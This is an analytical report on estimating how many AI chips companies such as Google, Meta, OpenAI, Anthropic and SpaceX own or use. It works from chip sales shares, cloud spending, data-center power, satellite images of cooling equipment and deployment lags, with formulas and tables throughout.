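For most custom chips, the owner is easy to identify. Amazon owns the Trainiums and, until the end of 2025, Google owned the TPUs. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers and doesn't name the largest ones in its accounts. The big direct buyers in its filings are often server manufacturers, which pass the hardware on, so treating them as owners would be a mistake.

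Nvidia discloses how much of its revenue comes from its largest final customers as a group, but the companies in that group change. In most quarters of 2025 it attributed about half of data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026 it attributed slightly over half to "hyperscalers", which also include Meta. Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's output, so adding it to the other four brings their share in the earlier quarters to roughly 60%. In the latest accounts, hyperscale customers paid $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

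Analysts have estimated how this total is divided among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated the number of GPUs for each.

| Company | Bloomberg, through January 2025 | Omdia, GPUs bought in 2024 | Share of data center revenue in 2025, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 13% |
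| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 125,000 | 7–8% |

Bloomberg's percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming hardware, so they need adjusting. If data centers bring in 88% of revenue, 19% of the total is about 21–22% of data center sales. Omdia's figures are more useful as ratios than as counts, since its total for 2024 is well below the total estimated from revenue and may cover only part of the year.

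The largest buyers' share of revenue is also slightly smaller than their share of chips, because they get discounts. If they buy a fraction *h* of all chips and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, their chip count is (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times what their revenue share implies. If they buy half the chips at a discount of 5–10%, this factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Meta's 2024 purchases can be used to test this method. An 11% share of 2.7 million Hoppers, adjusted for the discount, is about 310,000. Meta had no use for the chips made for China, so its share of the rest was higher, which raises the estimate to about 360,000. This agrees well with the 340,000 that Meta said in January 2024 it planned to buy, but Meta never confirmed the purchases, and the analysts may have used the plan in their own estimates.

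Capital spending is a rougher check. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That is hard to believe when AI was driving the increase in spending, so the table uses 13%. The check works less well for Google, which spends heavily on TPU data centers, and for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

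Reported orders also need to be checked against the price per chip. Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each, which is a normal price for one GPU. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on the same number of GB200s, or $100,000 each, but a GPU in a complete rack costs less than $50,000. Either Oracle's $40 billion also covers other costs, such as the building, or "GB200" meant a superchip with two GPUs.

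Dividing spending by a chip price also gives the wrong count for Anthropic's TPU orders. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom, which would buy 1.75 million TPUv7s at $12,000 each. But Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, described Anthropic's TPU capacity for 2026 as one gigawatt, enough to power only about 600,000. The orders may include complete racks or deliveries in later years. Even 600,000 chips would be 10–20% of TPU production in 2026, and Google would not own them.

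### Step 3: who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get a share of their parent companies' fleets. Estimates of that share depend mostly on judgment, as the one for Google DeepMind shows.

Epoch AI starts from the 5.0 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% of it, or 3.4 million, was up and running. Google Cloud used about half of that capacity and the rest of the company used the other half. DeepMind's models run in both halves, because businesses that pay for Google's Gemini models do so through Google Cloud. The formula is:

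**DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use**

The central estimates give a share of 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 46% (90% interval 32–67%), or about 1.6 million H100e.

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave that figure but didn't make clear whether it referred to power, money or computing capacity. The 35% is based on a comparison with competitors. Google seemed to have less business from corporate AI customers than Anthropic, whose models probably needed under a million H100e to serve all their users. Google Cloud had around 2 million H100e, so Gemini probably used less than half of that capacity.

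The evidence for the 57% is even less direct. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget item that is mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development and devoted roughly 900,000 H100e to it. DeepMind could have had a similar number of H100e, which would be about half of Google's internal capacity before counting any consumer products. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's total. If so, training took 80% of the internal half, leaving little for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini.

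Varying each input across its range shows that the estimate of DeepMind's capacity is least sensitive to the cloud share, the number Google disclosed. Moving that share from 45% to 55% changes the estimate by only about 75,000 H100e. Moving DeepMind's part of the cloud half from 20% to 61% changes it by 700,000, as does moving its part of the internal half from 40% to 81%.

Meta's recommendation systems for posts and ads use the same kinds of chips as its AI laboratory, and the laboratory's share could be from a third to four-fifths. Epoch AI calls this range "pretty rough".

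### From a cloud bill to a fleet

For a developer that rents, the estimator can skip the first two steps:

**chips in use = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)**

A developer with a long-term contract pays for all 8,760 hours in a year, whether or not it uses the chips. Using a price per H100e-hour gives the estimate in H100e.

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing $16.3 billion by a price gives the average fleet over 2025, which is well below the fleet in December because OpenAI was growing fast. If spending grows at a steady rate and each year's total is *g* times the one before, the yearly rate at the end of the year is:

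**year-end rate = year's spending × ln(*g*) ÷ (1 − 1/*g*)**

Here *g* is 2.4, so the year-end rate is about 1.5 times the year's total, or $24.4 billion. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, this pays for:

$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

Without the growth correction, the result would be 1.09 million. Epoch AI's more detailed model also has a median of 1.64 million, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Its separate estimate from OpenAI's electrical power is close, at 1.74 million. OpenAI's plans for 2026 support the year-end rate. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. If spending grew steadily from $16.3 billion to that amount, the annual rate at the start of 2026 would have been about $27 billion.

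The $1.70 is an average of older and newer contracts. It is halfway between the $1.95 that the model uses for Anthropic in 2024 and about $1.45, the middle of the 2025 range.

| Date and contract | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one year | H100 | About $3 | About $3 |
| 2024, one year | H100 | Just over $2 | Just over $2 |
| August 2025, three years | H100 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
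| August 2025, three years | H200 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| August 2025, three years | GB200 | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| August 2025, three years | GB300 | $3.96 | $1.57 |
| From October 2026, Google renting from SpaceX | Probably Blackwell | About $11.50 | About $4.50 |

The August 2025 prices come from a survey by SemiAnalysis. The price in the last row is about three times higher than the 2025 level and comes from the reported terms of Google's deal with SpaceX, $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX also suggests a higher price. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a data center with about 280,000 H100e and an undisclosed part of another. If it pays the same price per H100e-hour as Google, it is renting about 380,000 H100e in total. Two deals with one supplier are weak evidence of a market price, and the payments may also cover other services.

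Such a price can't apply to a developer's whole bill. At $4.50, OpenAI's $50 billion would pay for an average of 1.3 million H100e in 2026, fewer than it was already using when the year began. Most of its older contracts presumably keep their old prices. A better method is to keep the existing 1.64 million H100e at $24.4 billion a year and apply new prices only to the remaining $25.6 billion. This gives a 2026 average of 2.3 million H100e if new capacity costs $4.50 and 3.7 million if it costs $1.45. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple during 2026 if newer chips give it more computing per dollar, but the SpaceX deals are a reason to doubt that they will.

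Prices also depend on the type of chip. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which implies an annual rate of $10.8 billion by the end of 2025. At $1.45 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 850,000 H100e, compared with a median of 1.19 million from other evidence. The two estimates would match at a price of about $1.03. Anthropic may pay that little, since it relies heavily on TPUs and Trainiums, which cost less than Nvidia's GPUs. Alternatively, its spending may have grown mostly toward the end of the year, which would put the year-end rate above $10.8 billion.

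Anthropic's spending also includes the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to its models. OpenAI's spending did not include the equivalent computing at Microsoft, which could have added up to a quarter to OpenAI's fleet. Comparing the two companies' spending therefore understates the computing behind OpenAI's models.

The method can be tested in reverse on CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out almost nothing but AI chips. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's GPU fleet from other disclosures and assumed that customers paid for 80% of the hours, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell. This implies revenue of $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

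### The latest estimates

The most recent estimates for individual companies are for the end of 2025. They come from several methods, including some based on electrical power.

| Company | Owned, million H100e | Used for its own AI models, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 (4.3–5.9) | 1.58, by Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 2.3 (1.9–2.8), without MTIA chips | 1.00, by Meta Superintelligence Labs |
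| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | None |
| SpaceX | About 0.55 | 0.62, including rented chips |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 |

The five largest hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5%. Sales records don't attribute smuggled chips to China, because the supplier records a buyer elsewhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the capacity smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, enough to change China's total considerably.

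All these figures were out of date by late 2026. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it that year, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, 2026 sales would be at least 25 million H100e, more than in all previous years combined. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 40% of all the computing capacity Google had owned nine months earlier. SpaceX's fleet had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, and Anthropic was renting at least a fifth of it.

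### Why the method works poorly for CPUs

Each step is harder for CPUs. AMD reports its server CPUs and AI accelerators as one data center total. That total was $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the accelerators' share at 40–53%. The remaining $2.0 to $2.6 billion is mostly for CPUs, but AMD doesn't publish how much of it came from each cloud company or how many of the chips run AI agents. Nvidia includes its Grace CPUs in computing revenue. Amazon doesn't sell Graviton chips to other companies, so there is no sales revenue to estimate a count from.

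A cloud bill also allows a rough estimate of host CPUs. OpenAI's 1.64 million H100e would be about a million GPUs at the average of 1.6 H100e each. With 12 CPU cores per Hopper and 36 per Blackwell in a GB200 system, those GPUs would come with roughly 20 million cores. Any separate CPU servers would add to that number and lower the GPU estimate, since part of the $16.3 billion would have paid for them. If they took 10% of the bill, for example, the GPU estimate would fall to about 1.48 million H100e. The reported spending doesn't show how much, if any, went to such servers.

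## Estimating a fleet from electrical power and buildings

An AI data center can't run more chips than it can power. If a company discloses its electrical capacity, or if someone can work it out from the buildings, one division gives the number of chips:

**chips = IT power ÷ IT power per installed chip**

When the stated figure covers the whole facility, the estimator first divides it by the PUE. The method doesn't use price or revenue data, so it is a useful check on estimates from sales and spending.

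### Watts per chip and chips per gigawatt

Epoch AI calculates the IT power per installed chip by dividing the rated power of a complete server by its number of accelerators, then multiplying by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment in the building. An eight-GPU H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Adding 14% brings this to about 1,450 watts.

| Accelerator | IT power per installed chip, watts | Chips per gigawatt of IT power | H100e per gigawatt |
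|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 930 | 1.08 million | 0.34 million |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,450 | 690,000 | 0.69 million |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB200 system | 2,090 | 480,000 | 1.2 million |
| Nvidia GPU in a GB300 system | 2,220 | 450,000 | 1.1 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 870 | 1.15 million | 0.75 million |
| Google TPUv7 | 1,670 | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,700–2,500 | 400,000–580,000 | 3.6–5.2 million |

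A gigawatt of GB200 systems has 30% fewer chips than a gigawatt of H100s but about 75% more computing capacity. A gigawatt of Trainium2 has the most chips in the table but only 10% more capacity than a gigawatt of H100s.

The last three rows are less certain than the others. Amazon hasn't published full specifications for its Trainium2 servers, so Epoch AI estimated their power. The TPUv7 row comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which lists 125,600 of the chips at a 210-megawatt site. The power per chip in that row is also an estimate, because Epoch AI calculates a TPU's installed power by multiplying the chip's own rating by 1.74, the ratio for an Nvidia GB200 rack.

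For Rubin, the limits are Nvidia's two planning figures, 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center and about 8,000 racks in a gigawatt. The capacity column assumes 9 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's plan for a campus in Cedar Rapids, as revised in October 2026, implies about the same number, but the earlier version seemed to imply 11. The total in The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* fits these figures. SpaceX expects to pass two gigawatts by the end of 2026, and CEO Elon Musk wants to be closer to ten than to five a year later. Adding the minimum of 5.5 gigawatts this implies would take 2.2 million Rubins at 2,500 watts each.

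SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed before the company sold shares to the public in 2026, supports the figures for the H100 and the Blackwells. It lists clusters of about 100,000 H100s at 130 megawatts, 110,000 GB200s at 210 megawatts, and 110,000 GB300s at 220 megawatts. These come to 1,300, 1,910 and 2,000 watts per GPU, all within 5% of Epoch AI's figures for server power. The agreement is only between two sets of ratings, because SpaceX calculates its "Nameplate Compute Draw" by multiplying its GPU count by each model's power draw. SpaceX's megawatts also seem to leave out the extra 14% for other computing equipment. An estimator who treated the 210 megawatts as total IT power would get 100,000 GPUs instead of 110,000.

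Mistaking facility power for IT power causes a larger error. The developer of a site in Shackelford County, Texas, one of the data centers planned for OpenAI, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates the facility's total power at about 2 gigawatts, because Texas summers are hot and the site's cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling. The IT power is enough for 670,000 GB200 GPUs, but treating the facility total as IT power would give an estimate of 960,000.

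News reports on electricity use may give average consumption, which is lower than capacity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An estimator who starts from consumption therefore has to divide by 0.6 to 0.8 as well as by the PUE.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100e in three steps.

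1. **Decide what the gigawatts measure.** OpenAI didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because the industry usually quotes it and partly because the other reading leads to a "surprisingly low" total of just over a million H100e. After allowances for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, the median is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.
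2. **Divide the power among chip generations.** OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so the chips it added in earlier years should still be in use. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. The division has to be by power and not by number of chips. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and GB200 GPUs, the GB200s would get 59% of the megawatts.
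3. **Convert to chips and then to H100e.** Each generation's power, divided by its watts per chip, gives a number of chips. Multiplying by H100e per chip and adding up the generations gives the total.

A shortcut gives nearly the same result as the full model. With about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, the average GPU accounts for 1,710 watts and 1.62 H100e. Dividing 1,950 megawatts by 1,710 watts gives 1.14 million GPUs, or 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's median is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The shortcut's estimate is probably higher because it leaves out the old A100s, which do much less computing per watt.

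The estimate depends on the mix of chips. The same 1,950 megawatts would correspond to 1.3 million H100e if every GPU were a Hopper and 2.4 million if every GPU were in a GB200 system.

The spending-based estimate, 1.64 million H100e, is only 6% lower. It uses a cloud bill and rental prices, so it shares few inputs with the power-based estimate, which uses watts and Nvidia's sales mix. Since H100s and GB200s cost about the same per H100e-hour in 2025, the spending figure hardly depends on the chip mix.

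Still, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI preferred the IT reading of the 1.9 gigawatts partly because the facility reading gave a total that seemed too low. If it seemed low because of other evidence about OpenAI's fleet, such as its spending, then the power estimate wasn't independent of that evidence. Both estimates also probably leave out the computing that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so we can't tell from their agreement whether that omission matters. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100e, a gap of more than 30%, which suggests that the close match a year later was partly luck. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI gave its power for the date in question, while the reported spending covers a whole year.

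Nvidia's annual report provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate, which would give OpenAI about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. In the report, Nvidia says that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through purchases of cloud services. Companies often name customers that bring in over 10% of revenue, but Nvidia didn't say whether this one brought in that much.

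### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

The power figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small and may not have known the true number, Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The bottom of this range also covers most of the risk that the memo meant facility power.

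Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Nvidia's sales mix can't be used to divide up the power. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's chips and the TPUs deliver nearly the same computing per watt and treats them as one group, with 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 delivers 754 and probably accounted for about 52% of the power. The calculation is:

1,377 megawatts × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

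The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the total power. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million, so a rough guess at the share is good enough.

Amazon's chip total makes it plausible that about half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2. The 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed by early 2026 would need about 1.2 gigawatts. At that share, Anthropic would have been using nearly 60% of them, which is reasonable for by far the largest outside customer. The fleet total also fits Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites built for Anthropic, which probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

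### How to read a building

When a company discloses nothing, the estimator can look at its buildings. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, which are visible in satellite images. Rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

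Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its type, its size and its fans. The formula is:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead exists because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, an image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

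Most estimates are less accurate than that. At sites where the model could be checked against other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

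Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners need air-quality permits. These permits usually state how many generators a site has and how large they are, which an image may not show. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest AI data centers increasingly install less. Analysts can also estimate power from substations and gas turbines, and builders sometimes publish their own figures. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building for the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

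Electrical power and buildings don't show which chips a data center contains. If the owner hasn't said, Epoch AI assumes the chips are the types that the owner had bought about a quarter earlier. That assumption can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than the power estimate does. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its list of chips at a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e.

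### Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the best-documented large sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100e after an expansion in June 2026. In the table, the power figures are divided by 2,185 watts, the average per GPU in a mix of one GB200 to every three GB300s.

| Evidence | Power | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters described in SpaceX's filing | Over 830 MW for servers | At least 440,000 |
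| Epoch AI's estimate of IT power | 946 MW | 433,000 |
| Capacity of the gas turbines | About 900 MW | 412,000 |
| Capacity of the cooling equipment | About 850 MW | 389,000 |
| Count published by Cleanview | Would need 1,200 MW | About 550,000 |

The first two rows are the same evidence. SpaceX's filing gives 210 and 220 megawatts for the first two clusters and over 400 for the third, and multiplying the sum by 1.14 gives Epoch AI's 946. The turbines and the cooling equipment are separate evidence that the site could run roughly this many GPUs, but they don't show that SpaceX had installed that many. SpaceX's filing described the third cluster as a future expansion, but Epoch AI concluded from the equipment on the site that SpaceX had completed it.

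Cleanview's count of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s combined is 25% higher. It comes from SpaceX's early claims. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt when a satellite image showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. That much cooling would support about 160,000 GPUs, so 550,000 can only have been a plan at the time.

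The claim may have been nearly true by mid-2026. SpaceX reported a nameplate draw of 1.0 gigawatt for all its sites at the end of March and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. Its older site, Colossus 1, has about 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, which draw about 320 megawatts by SpaceX's own figures for watts per GPU. Adding the clusters at Colossus 2 gives about 750 megawatts for March and 1,150 for June, each about 250 megawatts less than SpaceX reported. If SpaceX had counted watts differently, the gap would probably have grown with the fleet, so it more likely comes from GPUs that the filing didn't list. At 2,000 watts each, 250 megawatts would supply about 125,000 GPUs. If they were all at Colossus 2, that site would have had around 565,000 GPUs.

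SpaceX's total rose again, to 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). In early November, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Either the new GPUs went elsewhere or the estimate was out of date.

### Planned power, running power and half-empty halls

Most of the large power figures in the news are plans, which can shrink or be delayed. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts each that have been publicly announced since early 2021. Site rankings also depend on whether they use planned or current power. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 is second by current IT power but fifth by planned power. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is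 first by planned power, with 2,263 megawatts expected in 2028, but is not among the top three today. Microsoft paused construction of the site's second phase in January 2025.

A building with working power and cooling may still lack chips. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026) reports that SpaceX deliberately plans to build more power and cooling than it has GPUs to use. Musk's target for the end of 2027 is 20 gigawatts of this infrastructure, though he doesn't expect to reach it. He

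 expects no more than about 10 gigawatts of installed GPUs by then. An estimator who counted cooling units at these sites could get twice the true number of chips. A chip count or a nameplate figure from the company is better evidence where one exists.

Estimates for a single site can also go out of date within days. Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene from 421 to 618 megawatts on October 28, 2026, and to 824 on November 1. Any total should include the date of the underlying images or documents, as well as the publication date.

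Adding up a company's known sites usually underestimates its fleet. Epoch AI estimates that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's running AI capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Data centers below 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Rental contracts often don't reveal which customer uses which building, or how much of it.

### Why CPU fleets are hard to see

This method mostly misses CPUs for AI agents. A cloud company can put them in ordinary data centers, where they share halls with servers for thousands of other customers. The standard AWS building has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it, even though such a building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

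CPU fleets also need little power compared with AI data centers. At 2.2 watts per core, the figure for Arm's new processor, 20 to 100 million cores would draw 44 to 220 megawatts, plus whatever the rest of the servers need. The largest AI site on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts. If that estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the error would be larger than the power of the whole CPU fleet.

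A power estimate can still reveal a mistaken unit. If "tens of millions of Graviton cores" meant tens of millions of 192-core chips, even 20 million chips would draw about 8.4 gigawatts at Arm's rate, more than half the combined IT power of the 96 AI data centers on Epoch AI's list.

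## From announced chips to running chips, now and at a future date

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts was capacity already in use, so an estimate based on it needs no discount for chips that aren't running yet. Estimates based on most announcements and sales figures do need this discount, which is the last factor in the chain, the share running at date *t*. Few public counts separate running chips from the rest, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) has separate figures for deployed, installing and announced Nvidia GPUs.

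### How long each stage takes

Epoch AI notes that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. Company statements and news reports give a rough idea:

| Stage | Evidence on its length |
|---|---|
| Order | Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, a few months before Nvidia shipped its first Blackwells |
| Manufacture | Buyers of server CPUs were waiting about six months for delivery in spring 2026 |
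| Delivery | No good public figure; many chips go to a server manufacturer first |
| Installation | About three months at CoreWeave in May 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of that year |
| Power-up | Overheating racks delayed many GB200s by months in early 2025 |
| Customer use | Almost at once if the site is already running, or over a year or more if the contract builds up gradually |

CoreWeave measured its three months from delivery to the first revenue, so the figure covers the last three stages together.

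Some chip orders are never filled. Customers canceled or postponed part of their GB200 orders because of the overheating, according to Epoch AI. A supplier's sales target is even weaker evidence than an order. Intel told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It then seems to have stopped publishing Gaudi revenue, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of related inventory. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met the target.

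Even after a chip is sold, it may not run for months. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, but the recipient may be a server manufacturer that still has to assemble the servers and ship them. Epoch AI allows half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use, with a median of one quarter. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recently begun shipping its newest chips, the Rubins, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026. With a lag of up to two quarters, many of the Rubins sold that autumn may not run until 2027.

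The discount for the lag is less reliable for Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's chips. Their sales estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it is unclear whether those sources counted chips sold or chips deployed. If they counted deployed chips, applying the full discount would subtract the lag twice.

Industry-wide problems are hard to see at the time but easier to judge later. Customers may stockpile chips they can't yet install, but not indefinitely, so if a supplier's sales keep growing for several more quarters, its customers were probably able to install what they had bought.

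### The share running in a growing fleet

Suppose every chip starts work *L* months after its sale. The chips running today are then those sold up to *L* months ago. If the total sold doubles every *D* months, the total at that time was 2^(−L/D) of today's, which gives:

**share running = 2^(−*L*/*D*)**

| Fleet doubles every | Lag of 1.5 months | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
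| 6 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 9 months | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| 12 months | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 24 months | 96% | 92% | 84% |

Faster growth lowers the share of chips that are running because more of the fleet is new. A company whose fleet doubles in six months has bought half its chips in that time, and if chips take six months to start running after purchase, none of that half are running yet.

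The nine-month row fits worldwide capacity. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them (80%) were running if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million (60%) if it is two. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time describes the capacity added each quarter, whereas the formula needs the growth of total capacity. The two rates can differ for years after growth speeds up or slows down. They are close at present, since total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubled in just under nine months.

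An estimate for a single company needs that company's own doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025, both below the 79% for the world. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 to 4.98 million H100e during the year, doubling about every 6.4 months, and Meta's grew from 0.83 to 2.31 million, doubling about every 8.1 months. With a three-month lag, the formula gives 72% for Google and 77% for Meta. Epoch AI's figures are slightly lower, which could be explained by both companies buying faster toward the end of the year. The uncertainty in the lag matters much more than this difference. The 90% interval for Google's share is 55% to 88%, which on a fleet of 5 million H100e is a range of about 1.6 million, roughly Google DeepMind's total estimated capacity.

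Using a single lag for all chips also tends to understate the running fleet. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a company that stores two-thirds of its chips for a year and installs the rest immediately. If the fleet doubles every nine months, 60% of it is running. Using the average lag of eight months would give 54%, and using the typical chip's lag of twelve months would give only 40%. Both estimates are too low because they give too little weight to quickly installed chips, which make up a large part of a growing fleet.

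The formula works for fleets that grow through many purchases. A single order needs a schedule, and large sites often start up in blocks. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GPUs online by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. A straight line between those dates would put half of the second block online at the end of December. But satellite images suggested that only the first block was running in January, and Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second block was running at the end of the year.

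### Contracts that build up over several years

In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for computing through the end of 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. Dividing that average by a rental price would overestimate the number of chips Meta was renting in early 2026. CoreWeave had revenue of $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million, or $800 million at a yearly rate, about a third of the contract average. That rate is averaged over the quarter, so the rate at the end of March could have been higher.

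A simple way to spread such a total is to assume that payments rise evenly from zero and then stay level:

**full yearly rate = total ÷ (length of contract − half the build-up period)**

With a build-up lasting all of 2026 and a six-year contract, Meta's full payment rate is $14.2 billion ÷ (6 − 0.5), or about $2.6 billion a year. The first quarter's payment would be about $80 million, which fits CoreWeave's accounts. Spreading the payments evenly over the contract would make it about $590 million, almost three times the most that Meta can have paid. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the median price in Epoch AI's model of Meta's rentals, the full rate is enough to rent about 220,000 H100e, and the $800 million a year is enough for no more than 68,000.

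The error grows when an estimator adds up several new deals. Meta's reported agreements with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius would cost $7–8 billion a year at full rate, enough to pay for roughly 640,000 H100e. This assumes that Oracle's agreement, which has no published length, also lasts six years. Epoch AI's central estimate of the rented capacity running at the end of 2025 is only 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that none was running.

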